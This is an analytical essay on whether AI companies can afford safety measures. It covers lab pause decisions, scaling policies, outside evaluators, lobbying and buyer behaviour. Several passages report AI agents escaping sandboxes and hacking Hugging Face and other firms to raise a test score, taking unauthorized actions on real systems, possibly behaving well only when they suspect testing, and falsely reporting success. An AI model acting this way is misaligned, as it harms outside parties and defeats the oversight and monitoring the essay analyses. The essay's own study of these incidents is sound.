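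The main doubt is whether Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in a separate set of behavioral audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changes what the model does.

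By a rough calculation, suspicion of being tested could explain Mythos 5.2's 3.1% misbehavior rate on its own only if the model suspected a test in 92% of scenarios. This assumes that it behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 did overall, which was 39% of the time. If it suspected a test in 43% of scenarios, the rate would fall only to about 22%.

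That is possible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one test, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But a model can consider that possibility without acting on it. Opus 5.5 also did almost as well in the sandbox, although awareness of being tested affected its choices less often in the audits. Suspicion probably explains some of the improvement, but it would have to be very common and very effective to explain all of it.

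AISI once gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network that was connected to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The older model's lack of restraint could therefore do real damage. A low rate of such incidents for Mythos 5.2 in everyday work would be better evidence of restraint than another sandbox score.

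The Claude results suggest that models can become more capable and more restrained at the same time, but the increases for GPT and Grok show that this doesn't always happen. Much probably depends on what a developer trains for.

Other safety constraints can be worth less when an agent is more restrained. In the earlier example, monitoring the shop's agent avoided $0.90 of expected harm per complaint. If accidents fell in the same proportion as the drop from 39% to 3.1%, monitoring would avoid only about $0.07. Monitoring would then no longer be worth paying $0.20 for, either for the shop or for society, though it would still be worth paying $0.01 for. But if the agent behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, the shop still faces the original risk, and dropping the monitor would be a mistake.

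## What AI companies did when safety slowed them down

Like the agents in these experiments, a company that builds agents can have a target to reach and a safety measure in the way. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their written promises about what they would do in that situation. Yet after their agents broke into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026, both companies stopped some of their training. How much this conduct proves depends on what each company gave up, whether its rivals gave up the same thing, and what happened to its business.

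### Promises that depended on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to handle dangerous abilities in its models. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to stay more protective than the other developer. The clause suggests OpenAI thought careless rivals might one day make its own safeguards hard to sustain. But OpenAI didn't give up any safeguards when it added the clause, so this is weak evidence about how much safety hurts a company's ability to compete.

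Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it changed. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

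On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Its main reason was that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

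Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This problem would exist without any competitors, but competition makes it worse because a company that pauses may fall behind.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had, including its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include the kind of classifier whose overhead its researchers had cut to roughly 1%. It stopped promising to take more demanding measures alone, such as security strong enough to keep a foreign state from stealing its models. That standard is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund say Anthropic had concluded that meeting some of its commitments alone would be "prohibitively costly".

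This is the closest a leading developer has come to endorsing the middle version of the claim, that one company acting alone cannot afford the constraints. However, it applies only to a few very expensive safeguards. Anthropic also judged for itself what it could afford, and it had a stake in the answer.

The new policy also changes the starting point. Under the old one, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If two companies can see each other's safeguards and both start out strict under the old rule, neither has a reason to relax, whereas two that start out lax under the new rule have no reason to tighten unless one gains a clear lead.

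Anthropic did promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is more effective than its own and that it can adopt at a similar cost. It also began to publish regular risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but saw it more favorably after studying it more closely, particularly because the reports and goals make Anthropic more transparent. They were less worried than others about the loss of the pledge, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Six months later, Anthropic had paused some of its training.

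### A petition from inside the companies

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* counted more than 1,200 signatories from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and SmarterX later counted more than 1,300. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both signed. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

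These people know the companies from the inside, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they were predicting what would happen to a laboratory that slowed down, rather than reporting what had happened to one. They also wanted government help, which gave them a reason to stress that they needed it. And they were writing about the race to build more capable models. A laboratory that can't delay its next model by a year may still be able to put a spending cap on the agents it sells.

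The US government was reluctant to help AI companies slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His reason was national rivalry, which would remain even if the companies stopped competing for customers.

### OpenAI stops twice

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. OpenAI immediately barred its most advanced models from any job in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

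In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its new, more secure environments first, so some of the work on making models more capable had to wait longer. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products continued throughout. Forlini describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development for safety reasons.

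The break-in was not the only reason. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Forlini, the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. OpenAI therefore reported a result that went against its own interests, even though Anthropic had said such policies discourage companies from doing so. It also began to rewrite the framework.

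The delay to Astra was short. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. Astra was on the market by September 11.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. It was a few days shorter than the first, which covered training but not evaluation.

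Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient. The first round of spending had reduced the chance of harm (Δp in the affordability condition) by less than OpenAI had hoped.

OpenAI then made some of the restrictions permanent. In October it announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes controls for research, internal use and public release. A training job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI added these limits on top of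 the monitoring, which had an overhead of roughly 20%.

Permanent controls are better evidence than a pause that a company thinks it can accept the slowdown safety requires. After a two-week pause, the company can try to make up the time. But if models learn less without the live internet, OpenAI's restriction will hold back every model it trains. No law required OpenAI to accept the restriction, although it had strong reasons of its own after two escapes.

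### Anthropic's less visible pauses

Anthropic at first said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It said this on August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the two companies' positions a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public.

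About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also slowed down, after its agents took unauthorized actions on real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most of the training had resumed by the time it announced this.

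Some of Anthropic's training environments were probably still on hold on August 14, when the company said it had no need to pause. This doesn't strictly contradict its statement, because pausing some training environments is less than pausing a model. But anyone relying on Anthropic's public position would have underestimated how much it was slowing down. OpenAI also announced most of its August pause only after it had happened.

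In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that commits to slower development can make its rivals slow down too, but only if they know about the commitment and believe it. A pause that a company reveals afterward can't have that effect. OpenAI announced its first pause while Anthropic, its main rival, was publicly saying that it saw no need for one, so OpenAI apparently did not wait for Anthropic to promise to stop too.

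Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. The engineers could return only when their new teams had met certain security goals. Nolan reports that these moves began in April, three months before the July disclosures, so they can't have been just a reaction to those incidents. That month, Anthropic also revealed how good its Mythos model was at finding security flaws.

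Anthropic's job advertisements offer around $400,000 a year even to entry-level staff, so 150 engineers would cost roughly $5 million a month. The features they didn't build were probably a larger loss, but that loss is harder to measure.

### What a short pause costs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shifting toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described its pause of training and evaluation as a competitive cost. Neither statement includes an estimate of the cost.

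How much a pause costs depends on how close rivals are and whether they pause too. In a hypothetical example, a company earns an extra $100 million for each week its model is better than its rival's, then pauses for two weeks.

| Lead before the pause | Extra revenue with no pause | If it pauses alone | If the rival pauses too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
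| 4 weeks | $400 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 1 week | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

If both companies pause for two weeks, the leader gets the same extra revenue two weeks later. If the leader pauses alone, it loses a sixth of that revenue when its lead is long, and falls behind when its lead is only one week. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the same summer, so each probably lost less ground to the other than if it had stopped alone. But they didn't stop the same work for the same length of time, and other developers may have gained on both of them.

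*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11, after its first pause, OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity. OpenAI therefore did not have a general shortage of demand. But the launch of a major new model could easily hide the loss of some customers during the pause, and individual subscriptions are weak evidence about large business contracts.

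A shortage of computing power can also make monitoring more expensive. If OpenAI could rent as many processors as it wanted, monitoring would cost only the rent. But if it is already turning away subscribers and can move processors between research and serving customers, each processor used for monitoring could have served a paying customer instead. Monitoring then costs OpenAI those lost sales, which may exceed the rent.

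The pauses do not seem to have deterred investors. In early September, after both companies had disclosed pauses, they were reportedly still preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. Such a valuation depends on years of expected growth, so a two-week pause might hardly affect it. Nolan describes both companies as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers to a more capable rival.

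The pauses could also have saved the companies money. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting staff time, legal risk or damage to its reputation. OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused.

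These conditions make the pauses a poor test of whether a company can afford to slow down when nothing has gone wrong. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had just caused harm, so the companies had reason to expect more if they did nothing. In terms of the affordability condition, each company's own share of the expected harm had grown and become easier to see. Customers and politicians were also watching. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident, so a customer who left OpenAI over safety would not have found a rival with a clean record.

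Two laboratories stopped some of their work without an agreement and stayed in business, which rules out the most literal reading of the petition. Their pauses are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a company paused for six months while rivals that had had no accidents kept training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

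### The race to the top

Amodei argues that safety can survive competition through a "race to the top", in which companies can be led to compete on safety because staff, customers or the public reward it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the clearest account of this idea, with hiring as its main example. Many candidates joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few do so, Amodei writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

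The affordability condition counts what buyers will pay for safety (v), but it leaves out the benefit of attracting researchers who are hard to hire, which may also lead a laboratory to adopt a constraint. Freedman's remark about OpenAI describes the same pressure, since staff who care about safety can leave. The furniture shop gains little in this way because people who handle complaints rarely choose an employer based on its agent's permission settings.

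Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another's safety policies. Since Anthropic published its first scaling policy, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund say that these policies became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. They also worry that if the company that invented the pledge to pause calls it unrealistic, others may drop their own pledges without adding anything in return.

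Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a "race to the bottom", and that Anthropic's strategy has a drawback. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but it speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Amodei argues that Anthropic's record still supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

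Parts of that record fit the statement. Anthropic revealed the Mythos model in April 2026 but waited until June to release a safer version, which its head of product management for research described as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The April transfer of engineers is another example. Outsiders can't easily estimate the revenue lost in either case, because they would need to know what Anthropic would have sold without the delay or with the missing features.

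Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it sets the company back in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced by circumstances. His larger objection is that Anthropic races toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which encourages its rivals to compete on both. If even the leading safety standard is still far too low, the extra speed may do more harm than the better practices do good.

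Amodei concedes that a company can lead on safety from second place, though with less influence. Mowshowitz uses this concession to argue against the strategy, since it weakens the case for being first. Their disagreement depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the field and how much safer it makes other companies. Nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic for comparison.

Mowshowitz also sees a possible weakness in the hiring mechanism. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they admire a practice whether or not they care about it. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice helps them recruit. They might still adopt a useful practice, but would probably drop it once they noticed the mistake.

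Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon presumably gave up a well-paid job, which is good evidence that Coxon sincerely thinks the companies are moving too fast, but it doesn't show whether they could afford to slow down.

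The media scholar Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

If Anthropic is doing so well, its sacrifices can't have been ruinous. That supports Karpf's doubts about how much the company has given up, but it also counts against the claim that careful companies lose the market. A company can be less selfless than it says and still show that it can afford its safety constraints. Anthropic's success is weak evidence, though, about whether it could afford stricter ones.

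### Outside evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, regardless of what its rivals did (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

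The two further steps in Amodei's broader plan are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with other governments, including China's. The evaluators come first because, as in the coordination game, companies can't rely on an agreement to slow down unless somebody can check that the others are keeping to it. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without their losing their commercial advantage.

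The commitment probably costs little. A team of ten evaluators paid $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, less than one month's pay for the 150 engineers. Anthropic mainly gives up control over what outsiders learn. That could hurt the company if the evaluators find a serious problem just before a release, a risk that a rival without evaluators would not face.

Karpf doubts that the arrangement can work without a law. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. The evaluators may not be independent if the AI company's backers pay them well. If they earn a fifth of what the employees around them do, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud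 at its client Enron.

Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Being able to withdraw it is a serious weakness in a race. The binding commitment in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues works because the firm can't take it back when slowing down becomes expensive. Anthropic could end its arrangement at that point, though doing so publicly would damage its reputation.

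### What the companies lobby for

AI companies say they can't slow down alone because their rivals wouldn't. If that is the reason, they should welcome a rule that binds all of them, so their lobbying is a useful check on that explanation. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

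If Bores is right, fear of less careful rivals can't fully explain OpenAI's behavior, because an audit requirement would apply to those rivals too. Perhaps OpenAI thought the audits would cost more than they were worth, even if every company had to pay for them. It might also have objected to the details, to having different rules in each state, or to a state law that wouldn't bind Chinese competitors. The last two objections are compatible with sincere support for a national or international rule.

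Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that if competition was the reason Anthropic could not keep its pledge to pause, the company should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone. They said it was doing less than its own argument called for. In November Amodei proposed principles for a federal law, including outside audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Karpf had already objected in September that Anthropic favors rules that give it an advantage, such as requiring other companies to run tests it already runs.

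That objection doesn't make such rules bad. A company that already pays for a test has an honest reason to want its rivals to pay too, since being careful would no longer put it at a disadvantage. It also has a selfish reason to prefer tests that it finds easy and others find hard. A proposal that would slow the company's own most profitable work is better evidence of its sincerity than one that mostly burdens its competitors.

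OpenAI has since moved toward common limits as well. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before each step up. Altman and Brockman left open exactly where the first limit would be and what a developer would have to do to pass it. Until OpenAI settles those details, nobody can tell how much the proposal would cost the company.

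## Whether buyers reward safer agents

A company could earn back some of what it spends on safety from its customers. This amount is v in the affordability condition. The furniture shop's customers probably never learn which agent handled their complaint, so they can hardly pay more for a safe one. Businesses that buy agents from developers are more likely to pay extra for safety, and most of the evidence concerns them.

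### Why buyers may pay nothing extra

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain how hidden defects affect trade. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) summarizes his argument. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so all the cars sell at one price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, and some of them leave the market. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars leave.

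The same thing could happen with agents. In the earlier example, an unmonitored agent costs $1 per complaint and causes an average loss of $1. Monitoring raises the cost to $1.20 and lowers the average loss to $0.10. Suppose two developers sell these agents at cost and the shop bears every loss. The monitored agent is the better buy because its price and average loss total $1.30 per complaint, compared with $2 for the unmonitored one. But a shop that can't tell which agent is safer compares only the prices, $1.20 and $1, and picks the unmonitored one.

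The shop would also learn slowly from experience. After 10,000 complaints, the unmonitored agent still has a 37% chance of having had no accident, compared with 90% for the monitored one. If the shop initially thought it was equally likely to have either agent, 10,000 complaints without an accident should make it only 71% sure that it has the safer one. *AI Certification* (2021) classes an AI system's safety against rare threats as a "credence attribute", the economists' term for a quality that buyers can't easily check even after using a product.

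Price isn't a dependable guide either. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared companies that host the same open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found that price consistently predicted speed but not quality.

*When Life Gives You AI* found that people choose AI systems poorly when they have no information about them. In its experiment, 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether to approve a loan, using either their own judgment or one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Participants who knew nothing about the systems chose bad ones roughly as often as if they had picked at random. They improved very little, even though they learned after every decision whether it was right. A shop gets much less feedback if it has to wait for a rare accident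 to learn that its agent is unsafe.

### Labels, tests and guarantees

Other participants in the experiment saw an accuracy score for each system, though a third of the bad systems scored as well as the good ones. The scores still helped people avoid bad systems, and almost offset a doubling in the share of bad systems from three in ten to six in ten. When nine in ten systems were bad, people chose bad ones far too often even with the scores.

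A similarly imperfect safety label could help the shop. Suppose half the agents on the market have monitoring, and the label goes to all of them and to a third of the unmonitored ones. Three-quarters of the labeled agents are safe. If every agent sells for $1.20, a labeled one costs the shop about $1.50 per complaint on average, including losses, compared with $2 for an unlabeled one. The experiment didn't include sellers, though, so it can't show whether labels would lead developers to build safer agents.

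*When Life Gives You AI* also reviews labels in other markets. Hygiene grades led customers to choose cleaner restaurants and led restaurants to improve their practices. Public report cards in health care changed how providers behaved, but also gave them a reason to avoid high-risk patients. A developer could likewise prepare an agent for the certification test instead of making it safer in general. Models that can detect when they are being tested make this problem worse, and each update to an agent makes its old certificate less informative.

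If publishing test results is voluntary, companies with good results should publish them, and buyers should suspect those that publish nothing. Agent developers don't seem to feel much pressure to publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with all eight. Manus and the agent from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had one each.

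A guarantee can lead buyers to choose the safer agent even if they never read a safety report. If each developer promised to pay for any damage its agent did to the shop, the promise would cost an average of $1 per complaint for the unmonitored agent and $0.10 for its safer rival. The developers would have to charge $2.00 and $1.30 respectively, so a shop that looked only at the price would choose the safer agent. However, the promise is worth no more than the developer can pay, and it does not cover people outside the contract.

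### What companies say about risk

Many executives say that risk limits how they use agents. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) describes meetings that Dev Rishi, a manager at Rubrik, which sells security products, held with executives from 180 companies over four months in 2025. Rishi concluded that security and governance were the main obstacle to wider use. About half of the companies were still experimenting with agents, 13% were expanding their use, and none had reached full autonomy. Rubrik benefits from this conclusion, but an executive at the credit-reporting company Experian also said that poorly understood risks were slowing adoption.

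Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports on a survey of 500 large companies by Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% of the companies used even their most advanced agents for simple, rule-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

These companies are buying less than they otherwise might, but they are not offering to pay more for a safer agent. A developer that could convince them its agents were safe might therefore sell more agents at the same price, and that revenue would also count toward v. The survey doesn't show how much more they would buy or what proof would convince them.

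Companies seem to have grown more cautious about autonomous agents after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. VentureBeat asked companies that use these agents whether they let some changes to live systems go ahead with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. The share that said yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). The survey can't show that the break-in caused the drop, and the two monthly samples may have differed in other ways.

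Companies also keep using agents that worry them. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. Most of the 87% evidently hadn't waited for better controls. The accounting firm EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and also found that their organizations were adopting autonomous systems faster than they could control them.

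Even after an AI incident, many organizations don't change their AI governance policy. IBM, which sells tools for governing AI, commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives at large organizations in Europe and the Middle East. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 80% said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of those, 40%, or about a third of everyone surveyed, said their organization had changed its policy in response. Some of the others may have fixed the problem without changing the policy, or decided that it was minor.

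None of these surveys asked what a company would pay for a safer agent. A planned experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, will estimate what different features are worth to consumers by having them choose between AI assistants, or choose none. People may choose differently when they are spending their own money.

### What they choose when they pay

OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of AI models, provides better evidence of actual choices. *State of AI* (2026) found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. If price alone caused that difference, a company that raised its model's price by 20% to pay for monitoring would lose only a little over 1% of its usage. But expensive models also tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price, so the true loss would probably be larger.

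Buyers were paying for something besides test scores. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites data from mid-2025, when closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) had about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic even though they cost around six times as much as open models, which performed about 90% as well. Taboga attributes the premium to reliability, integration and the trouble of switching, and argues that the deciding factor for banks, hospitals and law firms is often assurance, including records they can audit and a supplier they can hold liable. Paying for assurance is close to paying for accountability, but the price data don't show how much of the premium is due to it.

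The share of traffic going to the premium-priced closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their traffic nearly tripled over those six months, but total traffic grew almost eightfold, and most of the growth went to open models and other suppliers. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, saving several million dollars.

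OpenRouter isn't typical of the whole market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, the buyers most likely to demand assurance.

### Cheap models from China

Some large companies also choose cheap models. In November 2026 two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees found companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. DoorDash's technology chief had said in July that a model from Moonshot was "better quality" as well as cheaper,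 according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot shared last place in the count of published safety information.

Mark Montgomery, a security expert whom Smalley quotes, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost." The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the trend to the spread of equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

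The committees were mainly concerned with Chinese influence and national security, which are separate from the risk that an agent deletes a database. Airbnb's choice may be reasonable with respect to that risk. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists Qwen as one of 13 models that Airbnb uses.

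Airbnb's assistant does much the same job as the furniture shop's agent. A company in this position can buy a cheap model and add its own permissions, spending caps and monitoring. None of the money it spends on these safety measures goes to the model's developer. Open-weight models make this approach easier, but they also let users remove protections. The House committee says a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model.

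External limits can't fully make up for a model that behaves badly. When Lee and colleagues tested models on office tasks, the best open model followed almost every document rule under pressure to finish, while the worst broke most of them. A buyer that compares only price and quality could end up with either.

### Does competition reward alignment?

Will Rinehart is more optimistic about competition. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). One such tool is Petri, an AI auditor that puts a model through long, realistic scenarios to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model scores the results. Misalignment scores for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell during 2025 while the companies'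 models became more capable.

A likely reason buyers would care is that an unreliable model is a worse product, though Rinehart doesn't spell out a reason. A coding agent that falsely reports that its program works wastes the customer's time. The customer notices, complains and may switch to another product. A developer that fixes the problem makes its agent safer and also gains sales, so this part of the safety tax can be negative.

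The falling scores don't prove that competition caused the improvement. xAI competes in the same market, but Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". Developers also train models on what they can measure, so a model may learn to behave well mainly in tests. Rinehart warns that the trend may not last, and Li and colleagues later found that newer models weren't reliably better.

The argument is weakest when the agent harms somebody other than the buyer. Suppose the developer bears a share s of the harm and the buyer a share b. A perfectly informed buyer who cares only about its own losses will pay at most b × Δp × H for the safeguard. The developer therefore adopts it only if

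k + d < (s + b) × Δp × H

The rest of the harm falls on other people and doesn't affect the decision. In the table below, monitoring again costs $0.20 and prevents $0.90 of expected harm. The shares are invented.

| Accident | Developer's share | Buyer's share | Others' share | Most that monitoring is worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the buyer's database | 5% | 75% | 20% | $0.72 |
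| Agent leaks the buyer's customer records | 5% | 25% | 70% | $0.27 |
| Agent breaks into an unrelated company | 10% | 0% | 90% | $0.09 |

Competition for well-informed buyers would be enough to get monitoring paid for in the first two cases but not in the third, which resembles the Hugging Face break-in. Better labels wouldn't help in the third case because the buyer already knows that someone else will bear the loss.

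Buyers may sometimes prefer the less aligned product. A company may like a sales agent that exaggerates, as long as customers don't find out. When El and Zou trained models on what audiences preferred, most of them became more deceptive. An agent that ignores a website's rules to get its user a better deal is also more useful to the user but worse for the website. In such cases v is negative, and competition pushes developers to make agents less aligned. The risk of lawsuits or bad publicity can counteract this by making the buyer bear more of the harm.

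### Is Anthropic's success a safety premium?

Anthropic has a reputation for caution and charges high prices. In Taboga's July 2026 comparison, its Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, Moonshot's Kimi K3 $15 and xAI's Grok 4.5 $6. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so the cost of running a fixed set of tests is a fairer measure. That cost was $5,631 for Fable 5, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2,437 for Kimi K3 and $640 for Grok 4.5.

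Customers could be paying that premium for safety, for capability, or for both. Fable 5 was among the most capable models available, ranking above Kimi K3 on a broad index of ability and coming first in a test of long office projects. Because its price, capability and reputation were all high, we can't tell from Anthropic's sales how much each contributed.

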